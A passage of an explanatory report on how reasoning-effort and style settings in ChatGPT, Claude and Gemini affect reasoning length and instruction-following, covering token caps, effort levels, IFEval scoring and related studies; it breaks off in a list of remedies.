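# Whether reasoning-effort and style settings change how reliably a language model follows instructions

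## What are effort and style controls, and what counts as following instructions?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything that came before. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built on such models, and all three now have settings. Effort controls govern how much the model works on a problem before it answers. Style controls govern the answer's tone, layout and chattiness. The companies present both mostly as a matter of speed, cost and taste, but researchers can test whether they also affect how reliably a model does what people ask. Any such effect would matter to people who choose a setting once and then forget about it.

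Consider a ChatGPT user who likes quick answers. She moves the slider labelled Thinking to its lowest stop (ChatGPT has no stop named "low"; the bottom one is Instant), picks a personality named Efficient, and asks for a detailed report on her town's flood defences. The model now has at least four instructions to satisfy:

- the system prompt, which OpenAI wrote and she cannot see;
- the effort setting, which calls for little or no reasoning before the answer;
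- the Efficient personality, which calls for few words;
- her own request, which calls for detail.

Suppose the model returns 300 words. It kept to the personality but arguably failed the request. The low effort setting may also have contributed, because the model did not plan a longer document. She cannot tell from the answer alone whether it did.

### Tokens, reasoning traces and system prompts

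Models read and write in tokens, small units of text that are often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Companies bill and limit usage by the token, so most effort controls ultimately control how many tokens the model uses.

A reasoning model is trained to write out some working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI says the trace for a single problem can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It charges developers for these tokens but does not show them the text. The trace can be much longer than the answer, as in a sample usage record that Anthropic publishes for developers, where 312 of the 348 tokens the model wrote were reasoning.

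The system prompt is text that the company running a product places before the conversation. Custom instructions, which a user writes once and the product applies to every chat, come next, followed by the messages themselves. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing who wrote each part. Developers try to train the model to follow an order of authority when the parts conflict.

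### Three routes from a setting to a model

A slider affects the model's text only through software, which can apply the setting in three ways.

The software can control reasoning length by sending a signal that the model was trained to respond to, so that "low" leads to short reasoning and "high" to long reasoning. It can also count tokens and cut the text off at a fixed limit, which the model may or may not have been told about. Or someone can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "be brief" or "think carefully", which the model processes like any other request.

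A model can fail to follow a signal or a sentence, but it cannot exceed a cap. However, a cap can cut a report off in the middle of a paragraph. If the report then lacks the conclusion its reader asked for, the cap caused that failure, and it isn't evidence that the model tends to ignore instructions.

Anthropic documents all three for Claude. Its developer reference page, *Effort*, describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." At a low level, Claude still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide written around the older model Claude Opus 4.8, the software inserts the effort value into the prompt the model reads. A short script in the guide shows the effect through the prompt cache, a processed copy of text that Anthropic's servers have already read and can reuse only while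 the prompt up to that point stays the same. In the script, a second question about a long passage reused 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third request changed the effort from high to medium, and reuse dropped to zero.

So Anthropic's effort setting is also a kind of text. It differs from a typed "think carefully" because Anthropic has tuned the model's response to it; Anthropic calls it "a calibrated control rather than a wording-sensitive instruction." Typed requests also work on Claude. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message suppresses reasoning on that turn, but Anthropic warns that small changes in wording can matter and tells developers to measure the effect before relying on it. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, caps the combined length of the reasoning trace and the answer.

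When reasoning is active on Claude, the software also adds a hidden, specialised system prompt to support it. Any comparison of Claude with reasoning on and off therefore involves different prompts as well as different amounts of reasoning.

OpenAI's documentation explains the token cap more fully than the effort signal. Developers can set `max_output_tokens`, which again covers reasoning and answer together. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the limit before it writes any visible text, in which case the developer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. It recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens free when starting out. OpenAI's description of the effort parameter, that it "guides the model on how much to think", does not explain how the value reaches the model. OpenAI also tells ChatGPT users that typing "think harder" will not move them to a different thinking level, but it does not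 say whether those words might lengthen the reasoning within the level already chosen.

Google's equivalent is `thinking_level`, which Google Cloud describes as a simpler replacement for setting a thinking budget in tokens. That description leaves open whether the level reaches Gemini as a word in the prompt, a number, or a limit in the surrounding software.

### Effort controls in late 2026

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced ChatGPT's effort slider on 6 August. By late 2026 the slider has five stops, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. With GPT-6 selected, the first four (Instant, Medium, High and Extra High) all run GPT-6 Sol. The fifth, Pro, runs GPT-6 Pro, which OpenAI builds on a different model, GPT-6 Astra. A user who moves from Extra High to Pro therefore changes both the model and the effort, and either could account for a difference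 in how well the answer follows her instructions. The available options also depend on the user's plan. Plus goes up to High, while the free plan offers GPT-5.6 Luna and a separate Think button for harder questions. OpenAI does not say which developer setting corresponds to each stop, so a result measured through the API (the interface through which other programs call the model) cannot be assumed to hold for a particular stop.

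In Claude's app, users set effort in the model menu. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists levels from Low to Max, with a recommended level marked "Default" for each model, and describes thinking as a separate switch. App users can't turn thinking off on the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. API users can still turn it off on Haiku 5.5 at effort levels up to high.

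Many controlled experiments compare reasoning switched on with reasoning switched off, often in small open models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download), but this comparison isn't available for several of the leading commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reject requests to turn reasoning off. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, states that reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 3 Pro either. On Gemini 3 Flash, the "minimal" level makes reasoning unlikely but doesn't rule it out. In practice, people using these models can only choose between less reasoning and more.

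Google's consumer app offers the coarsest control of the three. Its menu used to show two levels, Standard and Extended thinking. Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change makes it easier to set up thinking* (2026) reported in July that the menu now shows only Extended, and 9to5Google describes Standard as the unlisted default.

| Control | Positions | Default | Documented route | Documented by |
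|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Thinking slider | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Not given | Not given | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API, effort | Some or all of none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Medium on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not given | OpenAI |
| Claude API, effort | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High; medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Signal written into the prompt | Anthropic |
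| Gemini API, thinking level | low, medium, high; also minimal on some models | Medium on Gemini 3.7 Flash; high on Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | Not given | Google Cloud |
| Gemini app | Extended thinking on or off | Off (Standard) | Not given | 9to5Google |
| Token limits (OpenAI and Claude APIs) | A number the developer sets | Varies | Cap outside the model | OpenAI, Anthropic |

Thinking budgets let a developer set a number of tokens for the reasoning trace. Anthropic used to describe its budget as the maximum Claude could use for reasoning, and noted that Claude might not use all of a large budget. Anthropic and Google have since deprecated their budgets in favour of levels, according to *Reasoning*, a page in the manual for Inspect, which is software that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains for testing models.

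The same manual is the best evidence that "low" effort is not a fixed amount. Inspect lets a tester request low effort on any company's model, then translates the request into a setting for that model. For Claude models from 3.7 to 4.5 and for Gemini 2.5, low becomes a budget of 4,096 tokens and high becomes 16,000. Mistral's reasoning models support only "high" and "none", so a request for low effort runs at high. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepts requests for low effort but currently runs them at high. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, computes a budget for models that need one by multiplying the token limit by 0.2 for low effort or 0.8 for high, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens and a maximum of 128,000. Low effort therefore means 2,000 tokens when the limit is 10,000, and 4,000 when the limit is 20,000.

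Even within one model, the effort level only loosely determines how much the model reasons. UK AISI found that the effort setting acts as a ceiling in GPT-5.6 models, which may write no reasoning on a prompt that looks easy, even at a high setting. Two different settings can then produce the same behaviour on simple requests, in which case a test made up of such requests would find no effect.

Effort is also easy to confuse with length. Anthropic's effort setting applies to everything Claude writes, including the answer and its calls to outside tools such as a search engine. But Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and that developers should ask for the length they want. If the user with the flood report were using that model, a short report would more likely come from her style settings than from her effort setting.

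### Style controls

ChatGPT has the most elaborate style controls that these companies document. A user can keep the Default personality or pick one of six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI describes Efficient as "Concise and plain", with a direct answer first and brief reasoning or steps after it. OpenAI also says that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do, but that claim needs separate evidence.

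How much a personality should affect a response depends on the kind of request. If a user asks for an email draft, a code snippet, a social media post or a résumé, ChatGPT is supposed to follow her instructions and the context, whatever personality she has chosen. A detailed report is not on that list, though there seems to be little reason to treat it differently from a résumé. If it is treated the same way, the flood report should be long and only the chat around it terse. If it counts as ordinary conversation, the Efficient personality applies to the whole answer. OpenAI also says that saved memories and custom instructions can override or weaken a personality, and that instructions during a chat can adjust it.

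Users can make finer adjustments with *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, which OpenAI is still rolling out. They can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. OpenAI mentions brevity among the qualities that characteristics adjust, but none of the four controls length, and the "less" settings for warmth and enthusiasm are meant to keep the answer just as long and complete. A characteristic applies to the current chat and later ones, whereas a new personality also applies to old chats.

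OpenAI's help pages on personalities and characteristics do not explain how either setting is passed to the model. The simplest way would be to add sentences to the system prompt, and a typed instruction can override a personality, which is consistent with that guess. But OpenAI could also have trained the model on each preset by name. Custom instructions, by contrast, are plain text.

### Scoring obedience

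In a lesson for ordinary users, Anthropic lists missed instructions as a sign of too little effort and work beyond the request as a sign of too much. It also recommends high effort for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a task needs "strict instruction following". This advice is plausible, and Anthropic has presumably seen many conversations, but it gives no figures, and measuring the effect would require a definition of success.

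A short program can check whether a response follows the instruction "Write at least 800 words and use no commas", but two readers can disagree about whether it follows "Write a detailed report". Researchers call a checkable requirement a constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test built on such constraints. It has 541 prompts, each an ordinary writing task with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types, such as minimum length, required keywords and output format. Programs check the responses, so scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but the programs can't distinguish 800 informative words from 800 words of padding. IFEval also doesn't check the reasoning trace, so a model loses no points for ignoring an instruction about how to reason.

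IFEval reports two pass rates. The constraint-level rate is the share of individual constraints that the model satisfies, and the prompt-level rate is the share of prompts on which it satisfies every constraint. For example, if a model is given ten prompts with two constraints each and misses four of the twenty constraints, its constraint-level rate is 80 per cent. Its prompt-level rate is also 80 per cent if the misses fall in two prompts, but 60 per cent if they fall in four. A setting can therefore change one rate without changing the other. Prompt-level rates also fall quickly as the number of constraints per prompt grows. A model that satisfies each constraint 90 per cent of the time, independently, satisfies three together only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

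IFEval has a strict version, which checks the answer as written, and a loose version, which checks it again after removing things like bold type and the opening or closing line. An answer that begins "Sure, here is your report" can fail a strict format check and pass the loose one. In OpenAI's samples, a request for a simple maze game gets an introductory remark under every personality except Efficient, which starts with the code. If a strict check requires a fixed format, a chatty preset could seem worse at following instructions than a terse one only because it adds an opening sentence.

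Average scores can also hide changes on individual prompts. In the following invented example, a model answers the same ten prompts at low and at high effort. Prompts 1 and 2 require at least 800 words, and prompts 9 and 10 forbid commas.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 80% |
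| High effort | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 80% |

The pass rate is the same at both settings, but four results out of ten have changed, which is a flip rate of 40 per cent. In general, if *b* out of *n* prompts go from pass to fail and *c* go from fail to pass, the pass rate changes by (*c* − *b*)/*n*, while the flip rate is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Because gains and losses offset each other in the pass rate, it can stay the same even when results change greatly for a particular user. Someone whose prompts are all like 9 and 10, for example, sees her success rate fall from 100 per cent to zero when she raises the effort.

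The same prompt at the same setting can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. A flip rate of 40 per cent between settings therefore means little unless we also know how many results flip when the setting stays the same.

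## Does a model keep to the effort level or token limit it is given?

An effort setting is itself an instruction, so researchers can test whether a model follows it, much as they use IFEval to test whether a model avoids commas when told to. A limit of 256 reasoning tokens is easy to check. Companies rarely attach a number to "low effort", so a tester can only check whether the reasoning trace gets longer as the effort level rises.

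### How training ties an effort level to a length

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. This procedure includes no guidance on how long to reason. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka describes two ways companies add it.

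The first is to put an effort label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and charge the model for every token it writes, at a price that depends on the label. In outline, the reward for an attempt becomes

*R* = *C* − λ(*e*) × *T*

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the number of tokens, *e* is the effort level and λ(*e*) is the price per token at that level.

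Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 in training, minus a penalty of 0.0001 per token at low effort or 0.00001 at high effort. If the model gets a hard problem right 70 per cent of the time after 500 tokens and 95 per cent of the time after 4,000, the average reward at low effort is 0.65 for the short attempt and 0.55 for the long one, so training favours the short one. At high effort the averages are 0.695 and 0.91, so training favours the long one. If the model gets an easy problem right 95 per cent of the time at either length, training favours the short attempt at both effort levels.

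Thinking Machines Lab trained its open model Inkling in roughly this way, with effort as a number between 0 and 1, though it has not published the exact formula. Moonshot AI used a harsher rule for Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a response that exceeds the token budget for its problem scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. Moonshot trained separate versions for low, high and max effort, with smaller budgets at the lower levels, and then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all of them. Moonshot estimated a budget for each problem, so even "low" in Kimi K3 does not mean a fixed number of tokens.

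The second way is to train the model on example responses that have the right length for each label. NVIDIA introduced the medium-effort mode of Nemotron 3 Ultra by training it on traces that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote at its own medium setting, so NVIDIA's medium setting is partly copied from OpenAI's.

OpenAI has not published its own method. In gpt-oss, the effort level is set by a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning effort: low", and Raschka presumes that GPT-5.6 works similarly. The effect of such a line depends on how the model was trained. DeepSeek V4's top mode adds an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted", but that sentence would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model.

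### How software enforces a limit

The simplest cap stops the model after a set number of tokens of any kind. Claude's `max_tokens` works like this, and Anthropic states that Claude never writes past it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows how much such a cap can distort a result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 93.18 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a cap of 1,024 tokens. With a cap of 8 tokens, which cut off every response, it scored 0.08 per cent. In a separate run with reasoning switched on and a cap of 256, the reasoning trace used all 256 tokens and left no room for an answer.

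Other software caps only the reasoning trace. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one such program, which counts tokens from the start of the reasoning. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software uses the scores to pick the next token. When the count reaches the budget, the program sets every score to minus infinity except that of the marker that closes the trace. The software then has to pick the marker, and the model goes on to write its answer.

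These caps can produce very different results. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, compared them on another small Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-4B, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With a cap of 4,112 tokens on reasoning and answer together, the model got 4 per cent of the questions right, because it almost never finished reasoning. When the software closed the trace after 4,096 tokens and allowed 16 more for an answer, the model got 60 per cent right. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the unfinished traces contained useful work.

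Cutting off a model's reasoning at a token budget sometimes gives better results than leaving it unrestricted. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), three small open models, including Qwen3-8B, did better under a suitable reasoning budget than with no separate limit on the trace. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports similar gains on some tasks and suggests that the cap ends traces that have fallen into repetition. Its budgets included a grace period of 500 tokens, so even a hard limit may not be exact. But in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell substantially on six models as the budget shrank, though it fell less for models that wrote short traces to begin with.

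Software can also enforce a minimum number of reasoning tokens. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) inserted the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning before it reached the minimum. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B solved 23 per cent without reasoning, 47 per cent with a minimum of 2,000 tokens, and 73 per cent with a minimum of 20,000. With a minimum of 24,000 it solved 67 per cent, which is only two problems fewer.

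### Asking for a number of tokens

Someone who can't change the software can still write a number into the prompt. Nothing stops the model at that number, and unlike an effort label, the number may be something the model has had no training on. We can measure how far it misses with the adherence error:

adherence error = (tokens used − tokens requested) / tokens requested

An error of zero means the model used exactly as many tokens as the prompt requested, and a positive error means it used more. Verma prompted Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K problems. With the 256-token limit, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on average, an error of (433 − 256)/256 = 0.69. With the 1,024-token limit, it used 735, an error of −0.28.

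| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: mean tokens used (adherence error) | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: mean tokens used (adherence error) | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 (+0.69) | 92.0% | 397 (+0.55) | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 (+0.30) | 90.0% | 479 (−0.06) | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 (−0.28) | 89.3% | 565 (−0.45) | 96.7% |

Verma concludes that both models moved towards a length set by the problem, overshooting small budgets and undershooting large ones. But the prompt asked for reasoning *under* the number, so a negative error, such as 735 tokens against a budget of 1,024, still complies. The share of problems that went over budget is a fairer measure. On Qwen3-8B it was 82.5 per cent at 256 tokens and 15.7 per cent at 1,024. The larger model's error of −0.06 also makes it look better at following the budget than it was, because its average stayed between 397 and 565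 tokens throughout, a range that includes 512.

Accuracy was roughly flat, which is unsurprising because both models nearly always solve these problems. Verma attributes the differences to chance. Length can still affect accuracy, as the AIME24 results show.

Models can miss their token limits by far more on hard problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B at the start of its reasoning on AIME problems that it had a budget of 4,000 tokens, while the software allowed 64,000. The average response shrank from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, still almost six times the stated budget. The average was also 23,400 when the stated budget was 16,000. Mentioning a budget shortened the responses a little, but the size of the budget seems to have made no difference.

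Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) found much the same on Qwen3-14B in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. Announcing a limit of 512 to 16,384 tokens and asking the model to be concise shortened the typical trace by 12 to 17 per cent, but the size of the limit made little difference. The median trace on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 3,740 tokens at the smallest limit to 3,925 at the largest. Adherence rose from 1.9 to 99.2 per cent because the larger limits exceeded the length the model would have written anyway. On their estimates, doubling the announced limit lengthened a trace by about 1 per cent. The Qwen3-8B results above show a stronger response, with traces 70 per cent longer when the request quadrupled, so the strength of the effect depends on the model, the problems or the wording.

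Carlon and colleagues could read the announced limit from Qwen3-14B's internal activity at the end of the prompt with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but accuracy mostly fell to chance once the model began reasoning. This may be why the limit had so little influence on where the reasoning stopped, though they did not test that explanation.

A token limit entered in a settings field can be just as ineffective. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens through a gateway similar to OpenRouter. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens at all three, because the gateway converts ceilings into effort levels for OpenAI's models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 averaged more than 1,000 tokens even at a ceiling of zero. With the ceiling at 1,024, 79 per cent of R1's responses and 52 per cent of Qwen3's exceeded it.

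### Effort levels on easy and hard problems

Named effort levels don't specify a number of tokens, and changing the level may not change how long a model reasons. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning problem, from arithmetic to judgements about causes. On arithmetic, the average reasoning trace was about as long at high effort as at low. The effort level made more difference on tasks with longer traces, but trace length still varied much more between tasks than between levels. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort level sets an upper limit on tokens, and that training determines how many the model uses on each kind of problem.

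The ceiling is their interpretation. They did not find a token count at which low-effort traces stopped, and in gpt-oss the setting is only a line of text. A penalty per token during training could produce the same pattern, as in the invented easy problem above, where the short attempt scored higher at both levels. Either way, a user who raises the effort on an easy request may see no benefit, which fits what UK AISI observed in GPT-5.6 models.

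Effort settings change reasoning length more on longer tasks, although the change varies widely between models. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with American employment law, compared low and high effort when the prompt included a policy memo that put pressure on the model. At high effort, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning roughly doubled, from 2,058 to 4,295 tokens, and the trace that Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned roughly tripled, from 908 to 2,954 characters. Qwen3 235B's reasoning grew by only 11 per cent, from 4,452 to 4,933 tokens. The Gemini and Qwen figures came through OpenRouter, which converts effort levels into token budgets for some models, so they may not show the effect of a trained effort label alone.

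*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to Claude Opus 5, 40 times each at every effort level. Higher effort made the model more likely to reason, but when it did, it did not reason at greater length. Even at maximum effort, it wrote a visible reasoning trace in only 21.8 per cent of runs. The figure was 68.3 per cent in other runs, which were in Korean and specified the thinking setting explicitly, so the prompt and other settings may matter as much as the effort level.

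A model that skips its reasoning at maximum effort hasn't broken any stated rule, because Anthropic tells users that the effort setting raises or lowers the baseline and that Claude "still sizes its work to the problem."

### When a shorter trace only means an earlier stop

If a lower effort setting shortens the reasoning and the answer is still right, the model may have reasoned more efficiently, or it may only have stopped sooner. The length of the reasoning alone doesn't show which happened. Suppose a model produces a 500-token trace at low effort and a 3,000-token trace at high effort, both ending in the correct answer. If the first 500 tokens of the high-effort trace already contain that answer, the low-effort trace just left out what came afterwards. If they don't, the model reached the answer faster at low effort.

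Carlon and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs on the same question at the same length. They cut off any reasoning that was still going, then recorded the answer the model favoured at that point and whether each run had already finished. They used questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader set with up to ten options per question.

Telling Qwen3-14B its token limit shortened its reasoning traces but did not make them consistently better at a given length. Accuracy changed by −0.5 to +1.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro. An instruction to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer had a larger effect at 512 tokens, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. Some of this gain came from earlier stopping, since 31.9 per cent of runs had finished with the right answer by then, against 18.2 per cent without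 the instruction. But accuracy was also 2.7 points higher with the instruction among pairs in which neither run had finished, so it seems to have changed the reasoning as well. By 2,048 tokens its advantage was uncertain.

When high-effort runs of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b were cut off at the length where a low- or medium-effort run had finished, the lower-effort reasoning gave the right answer 14.5 to 26.3 points more often. In another comparison, at a fixed 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. When neither had finished, the differences were small and inconsistent. High effort could also be more accurate when allowed to finish.

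In gpt-oss, the effort level mainly changes when the model commits to an answer, at least on multiple-choice questions. Low effort may therefore work better under a tight deadline, and high effort when the user can wait. These tests don't show whether the reasoning that low effort leaves out would have caught a broken constraint, such as a missed word count.

### Limits left over from training

Models can also keep to a token limit from training that the prompt doesn't mention. Developers usually cap the length of responses during reinforcement learning to save money, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer gets no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths with a cap of 4,000 tokens, then allowed it 64,000. It used about 5,000 on average, compared with 27,300 for the original model. On AIME problems, the trained model was 34.8 points more accurate than the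 original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points less accurate when both had 64,000. The researchers call this effect budget internalization and also found it in small models from Google and NVIDIA.

The model apparently learned to stop because the reasoning in its training examples had been cut off, not just because the examples were short. With a 64,000-token allowance, the original Qwen3.5-4B solved 78.8 per cent of the AIME problems. After training on its own correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, it solved about as many (83.0 per cent). After training on longer solutions whose reasoning had been cut off at 4,000 tokens, it solved 40.4 per cent.

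A larger allowance can't easily undo a length limit learned in training. Deleting the trained model's ending and inserting "Wait" added roughly 2,600 tokens on AIME but did not improve accuracy. Training with a stated budget did not make the model precise either. A version trained throughout with a sentence stating a 4,000-token budget averaged 5,600 tokens without the sentence and 2,500 with it, and its accuracy fell from 52.2 to 38.3 per cent. The experiments used models with four to five billion active parameters and mostly maths problems, so they don't establish that any leading commercial model has such a limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues think that training with explicit effort levels might reduce the problem, but they have not tested this.

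### Typing "think hard" at low effort

If an effort level is a signal in the prompt, other words in the prompt may compete with it. Raindrop's *Think harder*, a company blog post, compares the two. On GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, adding a message that began "Think hard about this problem" raised the average from 60 reasoning tokens to 114, about as many as high effort used without the message (113). At maximum effort, the message raised the average from 144 to 210. A request to keep the reasoning brief usually reduced the number of tokens, and both requests generally worked better in the user's message than in the system prompt.

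These results are compatible with OpenAI's statement that typing "think harder" doesn't change ChatGPT's thinking level, because the phrase could still lengthen the reasoning within a level.

The test is only an illustration, because it used three easy maths problems, and effort levels matter least on easy problems. The gap between low and high effort on Sol was 53 tokens, which a single sentence could easily match. The results for Claude Opus 5 are weaker than they first appear, because nearly all of the extra text was outside the reasoning trace. Adding "Think hard" at low effort raised the total from 424 tokens to 704, more than the 662 at plain high effort, but reasoning tokens rose only from 42 to 54.

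No academic study appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest evidence comes from Carlon and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-14B an instruction to answer early, which cut its median reasoning trace on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679. This supports the idea that wording can change the length of reasoning, but Qwen3-14B has no effort levels to compare the instruction with.

### Which controls guarantee a length?

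Only controls that act outside the model guarantee anything about length, and what they guarantee is narrow.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on all tokens | An upper limit on trace and answer together | Whether there is an answer |
| Forced end to the trace | An upper limit on the trace, plus any grace period | Whether the reasoning had got far enough |
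| Inserted "Wait" | A minimum length for the trace | Whether the extra reasoning helps |
| Effort level | No particular length | How much it changes on a given problem |
| Number written in the prompt | No particular length | Whether it has any effect |
| Number in a settings field | Depends on the software behind it | Whether it is a cap, a level or ignored |

A setting that turns reasoning off is a guarantee only if the software enforces it. For Qwen3, the software can insert an empty reasoning trace, and the model continues from there with its answer. Docker, whose software sends requests to several companies' models, warns that older OpenAI reasoning models still produce hidden reasoning when the setting is "none", and that this reasoning counts against the token limit. The "none" setting does turn reasoning off in GPT-5.6 and later models.

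The move away from thinking budgets has also removed one of the stricter controls developers had. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 that includes a thinking budget now returns an error. Developers can still cap total tokens, but that does more to limit their bill than to protect the answer. The settings that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for their chat apps don't include that cap either, so the user with the flood report can influence how long the model reasons but can't set a limit.

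## Does more reasoning make an answer follow its instructions better?

Controlled experiments give little evidence that reasoning helps models follow instructions such as "use no commas", although it does help them with maths and programming. Built-in reasoning usually raised or lowered the overall pass rate by only a few points, but it changed the result on many individual prompts. Most of these experiments compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about the choice between low and high effort that many users now face.

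### Asking a model to reason step by step

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a harder test with 1,150 instructions. Its constraints can depend on one another. For example, if a model has to write a summary and then translate it, a response that fails the first step automatically fails the second.

Li and colleagues had each model answer every prompt twice, once as written and once with an added instruction to reason step by step before answering. In a version of the paper that covers 15 models, they report that the added instruction lowered the share of constraints satisfied on IFEval for 13 of 14 models, and on ComplexBench for all of them. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5 to 79.5 per cent, so the drop wasn't confined to small models.

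Built-in reasoning lowered scores much less than a typed request to think step by step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied 90.6 per cent of IFEval's constraints with its thinking mode off and 90.2 per cent with it on. On ComplexBench, its score fell from 69.8 to 69.0 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 1.9 points below its ordinary model V3 on IFEval and 0.1 below on ComplexBench, though the two also differ in training. These differences are small enough that chance could account for some of them. The comparisons do, however, resemble changing a setting in a chat app more closely than a typed request does.

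The researchers also read all 541 IFEval samples and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see how reasoning had changed the answers. Reasoning sometimes helped the model meet requirements about structure, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format), and unusual requirements about wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

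In one of the paper's examples of reasoning helping, the prompt asked for a name for a fashion company and told the model to repeat the request before responding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated it properly only with thinking on. But the published trace never mentions repeating the request, so it gives no sign that reasoning about the rule caused the improvement. The model also settles on the name Cipher in the trace but proposes Thread in its answer.

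### Does reasoning draw attention away from the instructions?

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. When a language model writes a token, each of its layers combines information from the earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. These weights are called attention, and they add up to 1. The researchers marked the tokens that state the constraints and calculated the average weight on them:

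constraint attention = (1/|*C*|) × Σ *a*ⱼ, summed over every token *j* in *C*

Here *C* is the set of constraint tokens, |*C*| is the number of those tokens, and *a*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*. They averaged this over the tokens of the answer, then subtracted the average with reasoning from the average without it.

Constraint attention was usually lower with reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, it fell further on prompts where reasoning made the answer worse than on prompts where reasoning made it better, especially in the early and middle layers. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus away from the constraints.

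Some of that drop comes simply from having more tokens. If 100 tokens share a total weight of 1, each gets 0.01 on average. Adding a trace of 400 tokens lowers the average to 0.002, even if the model weights the constraints as heavily as before relative to other tokens. The measure also counts only attention to the wording in the prompt, so it misses attention to a reminder in the trace, such as one to avoid commas.

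The difference in attention between good and bad outcomes is harder to explain away, but it is still a correlation. Showing that low attention causes broken constraints would require raising the attention and checking whether the model breaks fewer constraints.

### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to undo the harm:

- Worked examples: the prompt includes three or four corrected examples of reasoning and answers.
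- Self-reflection: the model writes an answer, then reviews it in a second pass and revises it if necessary.
- Self-selection: the model reads the instruction and decides whether to reason at all.
- A classifier: a separate model predicts whether reasoning will help on each prompt.

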